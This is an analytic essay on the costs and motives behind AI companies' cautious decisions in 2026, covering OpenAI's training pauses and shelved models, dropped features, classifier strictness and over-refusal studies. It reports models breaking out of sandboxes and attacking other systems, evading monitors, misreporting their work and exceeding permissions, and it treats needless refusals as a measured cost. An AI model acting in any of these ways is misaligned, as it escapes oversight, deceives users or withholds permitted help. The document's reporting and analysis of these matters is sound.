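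OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work being monitored. These burdens fall on OpenAI, which gave no estimate of what users would lose by getting new models later.

OpenAI explained the pause differently to different audiences. *Pacing model development* attributes it to the break-in and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Both statements can be true, but a company has reason to prefer the second, because a planned pause is more flattering than one needed after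 an accident.

OpenAI's response to earlier warnings suggests how much the accident mattered in its decision to pause training. In late May, an OpenAI team saw a model using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after the models' activity had caused an outage, security staff opened an investigation. They rebuilt the affected service, and the hacking tests resumed. OpenAI paused training only after the models had harmed another company and the break-in was public.

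OpenAI seems to react to visible harm and neglect warnings that only its staff can see. But the company says the leaders who handled the July 5 problem did not know that the message board was significant. They learned how serious the problem was and that the public would hear about it at almost the same time, so the timing fits fear of blame and a sincere response to new information equally well.

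Politics may also have played a part. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve customers one at a time. By August, some members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reproduced. A voluntary pause might have helped OpenAI avoid a compulsory one, although no published document shows that this was its motive.

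### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a second reason for caution that the public did not know about. On August 7, it decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous abilities. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI slowed Astra's development, delayed its release and told the White House. A White House official described this notice as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Fortune, OpenAI's framework had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached this threshold. The company was thus following a rule it had written before it knew what it would give up by following it. It could have changed the rule, as Anthropic did in February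 2026, when it withdrew a similar commitment to pause.

The evidence that Astra could be dangerous was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In another assessment, it took control of a computer by getting a well-protected browser to open a file.

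Astra also seemed less likely to misuse these abilities on its own. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. The test doesn't cover the other main danger, which is that a criminal could deceive a well-behaved model into helping.

On September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders. It admitted that the safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. OpenAI did not estimate the size of these lost benefits.

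OpenAI was also willing to accept some known risk in releasing Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitoring when researchers told it to, and that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A company trying to avoid any embarrassment would probably have waited longer.

Marketing is again a possible motive, because "Critical" is an impressive label for a product. But it explains the announcement better than it explains the delay, which kept OpenAI from selling the product.

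### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

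This accident was minor compared with the Hugging Face break-in, and the public learned about it from OpenAI's own report, but the response was still broad. OpenAI explained that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Once that assumption failed, OpenAI could not rely on the argument for other training runs that used the same controls.

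The pause ended on October 1. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the rules that now apply from training to release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass one review before staff can use it and another before the public can. OpenAI says these stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

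During the pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on September 28. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to going ahead with tasks without the user's permission, sometimes using outside services even when this might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

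GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI identified these benefits that users would miss but again did not quantify them. Part of the benefit may have been inseparable from the danger. Jain said that the model had become more persistent, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. The persistence that helps a model finish a difficult task can also lead it to use forbidden methods when no permitted ones remain.

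The most convincing rival explanation is product quality. Customers would not want an assistant that misreports its work, so OpenAI might have shelved the model even if it posed no danger to anyone else. The timing also suggests a political motive, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. That could explain why OpenAI spoke so openly about the decision, but the poor test results gave it a reason to withhold the model anyway.

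OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it is at least as useful as GPT-6.1 would have been, the decision delayed users' access to a better assistant by a few weeks.

### Public accidents and private tests

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 differ in what the public knew beforehand.

| OpenAI's decision | What prompted it | Did the public already know? |
|---|---|---|
| Research restrictions and two-week training pause | Break-in at Hugging Face, with early evidence about Astra as a further reason | Yes, about the break-in |
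| Delay and restriction of GPT-6 Astra | Tests of its hacking ability | No |
| Pause from September 20 to October 1 | Agent reaching the internet during training | No |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of honesty and respect for limits | No |

Pressure from a scandal can explain only the first of these decisions by OpenAI. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is especially hard to explain that way, because customers had hardly heard of the model and were not waiting for it, and no outsider had reported a problem with it.

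But a company that fears blame can act before a scandal. Hinterleitner and Sager distinguish between avoiding blame in advance and managing it afterwards. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could expect journalists and politicians to treat a second accident as proof that it had learned nothing. A private test that predicted such an accident would be a good reason to hold a model back, even for a company that cared only about its image.

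Test results also make a later accident more damaging. If GPT-6.1 Astra had deceived a customer and caused a serious loss, a lawsuit could have uncovered the tests in which it had been dishonest. OpenAI would then have had to explain why it released a model its own researchers had warned about, which would have been harder to defend than an accident nobody had predicted.

This gives a company that cares only about blame some reason not to look for problems. But in August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every training run and test in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It had publicly promised to do better, so concern for its reputation may also have been a motive. Still, the monitoring came with a large computing bill and would produce more evidence against OpenAI's own models. The decision is easier to understand if the company wanted to know what those models were doing.

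## Features dropped or never launched

OpenAI's planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT is an unusually well-documented dropped feature. Sam Altman announced it five months before the company shelved it, and reporters learned in some detail who had objected and why.

### ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions

Adult mode began as part of OpenAI's plan to relax precautionary restrictions on ChatGPT. The company had added them during 2025 in response to criticism that the chatbot was harming some users' mental health. By March 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a user's death, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

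On October 14, 2025, Altman wrote that the restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He defended them by citing "the seriousness of the issue", but said OpenAI had since reduced the problem and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases, Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported.

Chief executives seldom acknowledge a forgone benefit so directly. Altman didn't estimate the size of the benefit, but he had better evidence of it than a company has for a product it never released, because people had used the freer version and could complain when it changed. According to Fortune (2025), he promised them a chatbot that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o", an earlier OpenAI model.

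The admission did not win over Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. Sherwood News reported that he quoted Altman's post and asked, "Is that why it has been recommending kids harm and kill themselves?" His reply mentioned only harm and ignored the users who had lost something. One hostile senator is weak evidence about the public, but Hawley was also circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors, so OpenAI had reason to care what he thought.

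### OpenAI's adult mode

In the same post, Altman said that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December, as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults". *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that in August he had instead spoken of resisting a "sexbot avatar". The Wall Street Journal later reported that Altman had suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's account, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he had not warned his staff about the post. OpenAI had introduced a council of outside advisers on wellbeing hours before the post.

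Critics responded at once. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Mark Cuban predicted the plan could "backfire hard" because parents would not trust OpenAI to keep children out. He thought parents and schools would block ChatGPT altogether before they had tested its safeguards. If he was right, OpenAI could have lost some users who had no interest in adult mode.

In December, OpenAI moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January, it briefed the eight members of its wellbeing council, who unanimously warned against the feature. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to get access to it. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after growing attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

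Some staff objected too. One senior employee left over the issue, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. In early January, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed adult mode. Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026) reported that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". TechSpot reported that her dismissal was unrelated to any concerns she had raised.

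OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode again in early March, this time without a new date, to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users right now". It still intended to release the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. Later that month, OpenAI shelved it indefinitely. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

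#### Danger to minors

OpenAI's model estimates users' ages from how long an account has existed, when its owner is active and how they use ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system at one point classed minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week, so that error rate would have classed about 12 million of them as adults. Not all of them would have looked for erotica, but even a 1 percent error rate would have let in a million minors, and at that scale some harmful case would almost certainly have become public.

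OpenAI replied that its age-prediction system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Several other accounts give an error rate of 10 percent or more without distinguishing minors classified as adults from adults classified as minors. The difference matters because an adult mistaken for a minor can regain full access by submitting a selfie, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

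OpenAI could therefore have classed more doubtful users as minors, or asked everyone who wanted erotica for proof of age. Either change would have kept out more minors but caused adults some inconvenience and loss of privacy. The 12 percent figure is a good reason not to launch with the age check OpenAI had, but a weaker reason to shelve the feature indefinitely, since a stricter check was possible.

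The council also worried about adults becoming dependent, which no age check would have addressed. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on erotic chats and emotional attachment because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". Waiting for such research can be worthwhile, but OpenAI gave no timeline and did not publicly say what result would lead it to launch.

#### Reputation, technical difficulty and a change of priorities

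The evidence for a reputational motive is unusually direct. According to The Next Web, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Investors were also alarmed because Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had recently produced sexual images of real people, including children.

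The investors' argument is an expected-value calculation that counts only gains and losses to the company and its investors. By "upside" they presumably meant revenue, which could be small even if many adults would have enjoyed the feature. About one in five American adults has chatted with an AI system to simulate a romantic partner, according to a survey cited in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). That suggests considerable demand, though romance differs from erotica.

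OpenAI also had legal reasons to shelve its erotic chatbot. It had just listed the lawsuits over users' deaths among the main risks to its business in a financial document for investors. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating how chatbots affect children. Here too, outsiders can't easily separate legal fears from concern for reputation.

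OpenAI also had trouble building the feature. Its models had learned to avoid sexual content, and when engineers trained them on material that included it, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were hard to filter out. This technical difficulty overlaps with concern about danger and blame, since a company that didn't mind such output could have launched anyway. OpenAI had already limited the planned feature to text.

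Finally, OpenAI was narrowing its business. In the same week, it closed its video app, Sora, and scaled back shopping within ChatGPT. It described Sora and the erotic chatbot as "side quests" and said it would concentrate on tools for work. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, called the retreat from erotica "simply a pure business decision", but he added that a company in OpenAI's position would not want to frighten potential investors with legal, regulatory or political uncertainty. His business explanation therefore includes some fear of blame. TechRadar's *'This was never just about sex'* similarly argues that a company preparing to go public becomes less willing to risk a scandal.

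In January, OpenAI knew about the danger to minors and the risk of dependence, and told its advisers that it would go ahead regardless. In early March, it still planned to launch eventually. These risks alone therefore don't explain why it changed its mind a few weeks later, unless testing had revealed something much worse. The investors' objections and the new business strategy fit the timing better. The risks still mattered, because without them investors would have had much less reason to fear a scandal.

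Shelving the feature may have protected OpenAI more than it protected users. Tracey Follows, a futurist interviewed by Axios, expected smaller, "less corporatized" companies to meet the demand instead. Minors may get past those companies' age checks too. But many children already used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and some who would never have looked for an erotic chatbot might have come across one there.

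In August 2026, OpenAI began moving younger users to a stricter version of ChatGPT (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). In October, the child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the teen version, found failures in five areas and called it an "unacceptable risk" (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

#### How a public register recorded the decision

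The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about harm from AI. Its entry on adult mode, *OpenAI Halts Launch of Explicit Content Chatbot Amid Risk Concerns*, classes the cancelled feature as a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly have led to harm. The entry's text is AI-generated. The entry lists the type of harm as "Reputational" and the affected party as "Business", although the advisers had been worried about users.

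The monitor sorts news into actual harms, possible harms, responses to past incidents and unrelated stories. It has no category for whatever adults lost when OpenAI shelved adult mode, though it could list the harm the feature might have done. The AI Incident Database, another register, also collects harms and near misses. A researcher who relied on such registers could count companies' mistakes in releasing too much, but not in releasing too little.

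### Features withdrawn after a public error

OpenAI shelved adult mode before it could harm anyone. In other cases, a company restricted a feature after an embarrassing or tragic failure, so readers can compare the remedy with the harm.

In June 2015, the Google Photos app labeled pictures of two Black people as gorillas. One of them, the software developer Jacky Alciné, posted the result online. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and stopped the app from using the label at all. In 2018, the magazine Wired found that the app still could not find gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys in users' photos. The New York Times found the same problem in 2023, when Google said that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

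Google may well have been right about that. The error was a serious racist insult, while the label mostly helped people find their zoo pictures. Even a company that gave harm and benefit equal weight might have dropped a label with so small a benefit. But removing it addressed the visibility of the error more than its cause. It did not make the app better at recognizing dark-skinned people, whose photos it could still mislabel in less notorious ways. Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates in the newspaper's test, which suggests that one company's scandal can make another more cautious.

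In November 2022, Meta launched a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model that could summarize research and write scientific articles. Users soon posted confident nonsense from it, including invented papers and a history of bears in space. Meta took the demonstration down after three days, and Yann LeCun complained that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it".

Meta left the model itself available for researchers to download, so anyone with the necessary skill could still use it to produce false science. Withdrawing the demonstration did prevent casual users from being misled by it and from posting more screenshots. Nobody documented a serious injury from the three days it was online. ChatGPT, which appeared two weeks later, also invented facts, yet OpenAI kept it online. Meta never restored the demonstration, but it began releasing its Llama models in February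 2023.

Google's attempt to avoid one embarrassment with Gemini helped cause another in February 2024. Image generators often draw mostly white people, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a wider range of people. When users asked for German soldiers of 1943, it drew some as Black or Asian. Within days, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, admitted that the tuning failed to account for cases where a range was plainly wrong. He also said the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and was refusing harmless requests.

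The pause was much broader than the error, since it also blocked pictures of birthday parties and doctors at work. Google had some excuse at first, because it could not quickly identify every request that might go wrong. But images of people returned only in late August, initially for paying customers and with limits on pictures of real individuals and children. A six-month pause is hard to justify by the harm from the historical images alone, but easier to understand if Google expected a second round of ridicule to be worse than the first.

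Apple's response to false news summaries was more targeted. Its iPhones used AI to condense several notifications into one, and in December 2024 a summary of BBC alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. After the BBC complained, Apple promised a clearer label. Following further errors, it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. It restored them that September as an option, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

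Apple kept summarizing people's private messages throughout. A wrong summary of a relative's message could harm one person more than a false headline would, but no broadcaster would complain about it. To that extent, Apple was responding to how visible the errors were. However, a false headline can mislead many people at once and look as if a news organization published it. Of these cases, Apple's remedy was the most closely limited to the errors.

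Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother sued that October, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death. The company added protections for teenagers, then announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by November 25, calling this "the right thing to do". In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle lawsuits brought by several families.

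If the chatbot did contribute to even a few deaths, a ban for minors is easier to defend than a six-month pause on pictures. The ban also took something from teenagers who used the characters harmlessly, to write stories or for company, and nobody has measured that loss. Yet this remedy, the strictest, came 20 months after Setzer's death, while Meta withdrew Galactica in three days. A screenshot is enough to show that an answer is absurd, whereas a company can dispute for years whether a chatbot caused a death. Character.AI also had more to lose, because open-ended chat was its main product. How fast the companies responded therefore depended more on how visible the fault was, and how little they would lose by removing it, than on how badly anyone was hurt.

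### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

OpenAI held back a text watermark, a feature meant to prevent harm. This kind of watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words that lets a detector recognize the model's writing. Teachers could use it to identify essays that students had not written themselves. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had debated releasing such a tool for about two years and that the tool had been ready for about one. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," a person familiar with the project said, in a passage quoted by Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*.

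In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. But *4th August 2024* (Willison, 2024) reports another survey in which nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. The Decoder (2024) concluded that the delay was probably due to concern for OpenAI's business. People often overstate in surveys how readily they would leave a product, but even a third of that loss would have been serious.

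OpenAI gave other reasons. It said the watermark survived light paraphrasing but not translation or rewriting by another model, so a determined cheat could remove it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* reported that some employees also feared detection would stigmatize people who use ChatGPT because English is not their first language. These are real drawbacks. A student who honestly used ChatGPT to correct her grammar could be accused of cheating, and a newspaper might report her case.

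The company still had a commercial reason to withhold the watermark, and the harm from withholding it was hard to trace. A teacher who can't tell whether an essay is genuine has no single incident to complain about, but the company would see in its figures if users switched to a competitor.

OpenAI moved faster on images and sound. It explained in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that it had prioritized audiovisual content because such content was widely considered riskier. That priority is reasonable, since a fake video can do serious damage. A company worried about blame would also choose it, because a fake video is easier to turn into a news story than a machine-written essay.

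The users' answers depended on whether a rival would have a watermark too, so a rule that applied to every company would remove much of the disadvantage of adopting one. In an October 5, 2026 update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was extending its work on marking AI-made content to text in the European Union, to comply with the AI Act. It acted where the law required it to, more than three years after it reportedly had a working watermark, though it may not be using the same one.

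## Cautious refusals and safety classifiers

A company decides how its chatbot will handle millions of requests before anyone sends them, so a small increase in caution can lead the chatbot to refuse a very large number of people.

### From a written policy to a refusal

A company usually starts with a written policy on what its model should help with. Staff then turn the policy into training examples, each pairing a request with the kind of answer the company wants. They might pair a request for an untraceable poison with a refusal, and a nurse's question about a lethal dose with a careful answer. If they write many examples about poisoners and few about nurses, the model may learn to refuse almost any question about a lethal dose.

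Next, people or other AI systems grade the model's answers, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Suppose the graders give a helpful answer 1 point, a refusal 0 and a harmful answer −20. Refusing then scores better on average whenever the chance that an answer would be harmful is above 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent. This is the same calculation as the release threshold, applied to a single answer. If the graders overlook what the person asking has lost and give a polite refusal 0.8 points because it looks responsible, the cutoff falls to just under 1 percent, even though the penalty for harm is unchanged.

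Many companies also add a separate safety classifier, which blocks every request or answer whose risk score is above a threshold the company sets. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt one. Staff rewrote the rules on which biology content to allow, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced training data from the rules and retrained the classifier on it.

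Outsiders can easily confuse a classifier blocking a request with the model declining it. According to Anthropic's technical documentation, a developer's software receives the label "refusal" in both cases, and a further code identifies any classifier responsible. The difference matters for reducing refusals, because a company can change a classifier's threshold quickly but has to retrain a model to change its behavior.

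### How strict a classifier should be

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. On a loose setting, its classifier catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. On a strict setting, it catches 99 percent and wrongly blocks 20 percent.

| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per harmful one stopped |
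|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
| Strict | 99 | 199,980 | 2,020 |
| Difference | 9 | 189,981 | 21,109 |

Because harmful requests are so rare, more than 99 percent of blocked requests are harmless on either setting. The strict setting blocks an average of about 2,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. But moving from loose to strict stops only nine more harmful requests, and adds about 21,000 false refusals for each of those nine.

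The strict setting is therefore right only if answering a harmful request is at least 21,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If a false refusal wastes two minutes of someone's time, answering a harmful request would have to be at least as bad as wasting about 700 hours. A poisoning is much worse than that, but an offensive joke is much less harmful.

However, most people who make a harmful request never act on the answer, and some of those who do could have found it elsewhere. If 1 in 1,000 harmful requests would lead to a harm that the chatbot made possible, the strict setting produces about 21 million false refusals for each harm it prevents. At two minutes each, that is 80 years of people's time. A company might still choose the strict setting for questions about biological weapons, where one successful attack could kill thousands of people, but it would need a better reason to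 use it for questions about ordinary crime.

A company with a blame ratio of 5 would choose the strict setting once the harm was about 4,200 times as bad as a false refusal. If the harm was between 4,200 and 21,000 times as bad, the company would block more than is good for society.

The company can also make each false refusal less disruptive by passing blocked requests to a weaker model. If that model answers almost as well, the user loses little, and a stricter setting becomes easier to justify. Or the company can build a better classifier, which catches the same number of harmful requests while blocking fewer harmless ones. When a company reports only that false refusals have fallen, outsiders can't tell whether it improved the classifier or loosened the setting unless they also know how many harmful requests got through.

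### Tests of false refusals

Early tests used harmless requests that look like harmful ones. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) describes two of the best known. XSTest, published in 2024, includes 250 safe requests, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" OR-Bench later expanded the approach to 80,000 requests. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would be an exact match. The models seem to have differed more in how strict they were than in how well they told the two kinds of request apart.

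Those models are now old, and *Blind Refusal* tests newer ones on a harder problem. Pattison and colleagues tested 18 configurations of models from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, using 1,290 invented requests for help getting around a rule. In most cases, the rule was unjust or absurd, came from someone without the authority to make it, or deserved an exception. One request came from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship.

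The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests to get around unjustified rules. Some of these refusals were reasonable, since an automated check found that more than half of the requests required knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. But the models also refused 59.6 percent of the remaining requests. In more than half of all refusals, according to an automated judge, the model had discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, but human reviewers thought the judge overcounted such discussions.

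The 75.4 percent figure is weak evidence of how often people meet false refusals in ordinary use. All of the requests involved breaking a rule, and helping with that may hurt someone or get the user into trouble even when the rule is bad. In the study, an answer also counts as a refusal if it offers sympathy or legal advice but doesn't help the user do what they asked. A tenant who wants to evade a discriminatory housing rule might be better off with the legal advice.

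The differences between models again show that a less strict model does not necessarily have better judgment. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of requests about unjustified rules, but also with 33.5 percent of requests about justified ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped with only 8 to 11 percent of requests about unjustified rules. Pattison and colleagues thought the Gemini and Claude models distinguished best between good and bad rules, but none both helped often against bad rules and reliably refused to undermine good ones.

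### Fear of screenshots or crude training

Some false refusals depend on a single word. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied eight fairly small open-weight models. They took harmless requests that a model often refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that their method rated as unimportant changed the rate by at most 2 points.

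The researchers tested one model on harmless requests that it almost never refused. Adding some of the words most likely to cause refusals to the end of these requests raised refusals by 37 points compared with adding neutral words.

Sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crime increased refusals the most, while "bomb", "gun" and "hack" ranked lower. A company that worried mainly about embarrassing screenshots might produce a model like this, because a slur in a chatbot's answer makes a more damaging screenshot than the word "bomb", although a bomb is more dangerous. Crude training could also produce this ranking, since people write about bombs in history essays and film reviews, whereas a slur in a training example probably comes with a refusal most of the time.

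Other results fit crude training better. Replacing a word also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests, as did adding words for a literary style, such as "poetic" and "whimsical". A company afraid of embarrassing screenshots would want to prevent this. Words that the researchers had expected to reduce refusals, including ones suggesting an educational or authorized purpose, did not make the models more likely to answer harmful requests.

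Fear of blame and crude training can also contribute to needless refusals at different steps. Fear of blame may influence how heavily graders penalize a harmful answer compared with a needless refusal, which affects how many harmless requests the model refuses. Crude training then affects which harmless requests it refuses. To measure the influence of blame, researchers would need to see the grading instructions rather than rely on a list of words that trigger refusals.

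Declining to answer sometimes hides an error that would otherwise be visible. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic models played a guessing game. A fictional participant reported the color of a chip drawn from one of two urns, and the model estimated how often that participant's reports were true. An estimate of 50 percent made the report worthless, because the report would be as likely to be wrong as right.

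The researchers changed only the description of the participant. In the configuration with the widest gap, the model treated the report as worthless in 46 percent of sessions when the participant was described as Black and in 9 percent when the participant was described as white. The models often justified this as impartiality. When they did estimate the participant's reliability, their estimates were slightly higher for Black participants, so a check limited to those sessions would have found no bias against them.

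If the model in that configuration estimated 80 percent reliability whenever it made a judgment, its average across all sessions, including those without a judgment, would be 77 percent for the white participant and 66 percent for the Black participant.

Developers might train models to decline to make racist judgments because nobody can screenshot a judgment that was never made, or because they sincerely want the models to be fair. Warning the models that some reports were inaccurate, an obvious remedy to try, roughly doubled the rate at which they dismissed reports. Arnold and colleagues had more success with twelve rounds of feedback, in which they scored the model's trust in each report and then told it whether the report had been true. The gap in trust nearly disappeared in four of the five configurations they tested this way. Similarly, in Leaver's model of regulators, the bias disappears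 once outsiders learn about every mistake.

### OpenAI's Model Spec and safe completions

OpenAI has tried to make refusals depend less on guesses about who is asking. Its Model Spec, published in May 2024, describes how its models should behave. In one example, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The Model Spec recommends a helpful answer, even though a thief could pretend to be a shopkeeper. OpenAI reasoned that a model can't reliably tell the two apart, and that this kind of misuse is better treated as the user's wrongdoing than as the model's.

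That rule protects OpenAI from blame only if the public agrees with it. The public might well agree about shoplifting, but it would be much less forgiving if someone lied about being a chemist and then poisoned a town's water.

In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions with GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier models had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable, then answer it fully or refuse. With safe completions, graders score the answer, rather than the request, for safety and helpfulness, and the training multiplies the two scores.

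Suppose a nurse asks about a lethal dose. A full answer that would also help a poisoner might score 0.2 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a product of 0.2. A flat refusal might score 1 and 0.1, for a product of 0.1. An answer that explains the maximum safe dose and the signs of an overdose, but not how to hide one, might score 0.9 and 0.7, for a product of 0.63. Training would therefore favor the partial answer. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than its earlier model o3 on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and that its remaining unsafe answers were less serious.

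A partial answer still withholds something. GPT-5.4, a later model, was among the least helpful in *Blind Refusal*, perhaps partly because that study counts a careful answer as a refusal if it leaves out the step the user needed. A partial answer can also be harder to recognize than a refusal. The nurse knows when a chatbot refuses, but she may not notice that its answer about overdoses is incomplete.

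### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, two months after limiting Mythos Preview to selected organizations. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to approved partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that the public version automatically passed higher-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. These included requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and apparent attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

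Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because its models had become much better at real scientific work and well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research. Mythos 5 had outperformed specialized AI systems at one step in designing the viruses that deliver gene therapy, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

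Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's safeguards were "overly broad" and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner. In August, it explained that the model had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while Anthropic improved the classifier. Caution about individual requests thus allowed the company to be bolder about the release. It also had a commercial reason to launch early, since it had confidentially filed to go public about a week before.

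The false refusals came from a deliberate "safety margin", which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as requests that the company's classifiers block although they are probably harmless. Some harmful requests closely resemble harmless ones, so blocking both catches more of the harmful ones. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. A minor jailbreak may unlock only harmless requests within the margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin for hacking requests much larger than for any earlier model.

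Researchers soon ran into the biology block. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a program that estimates gene activity from genetic sequencing data. On the day of the launch, he asked Fable 5 to help translate it into another programming language. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) reports that the system immediately flagged his detailed request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. He had already translated other programs from his laboratory with Opus models, and salmon was eventually translated too, but he lost some time and whatever Fable 5 would have added.

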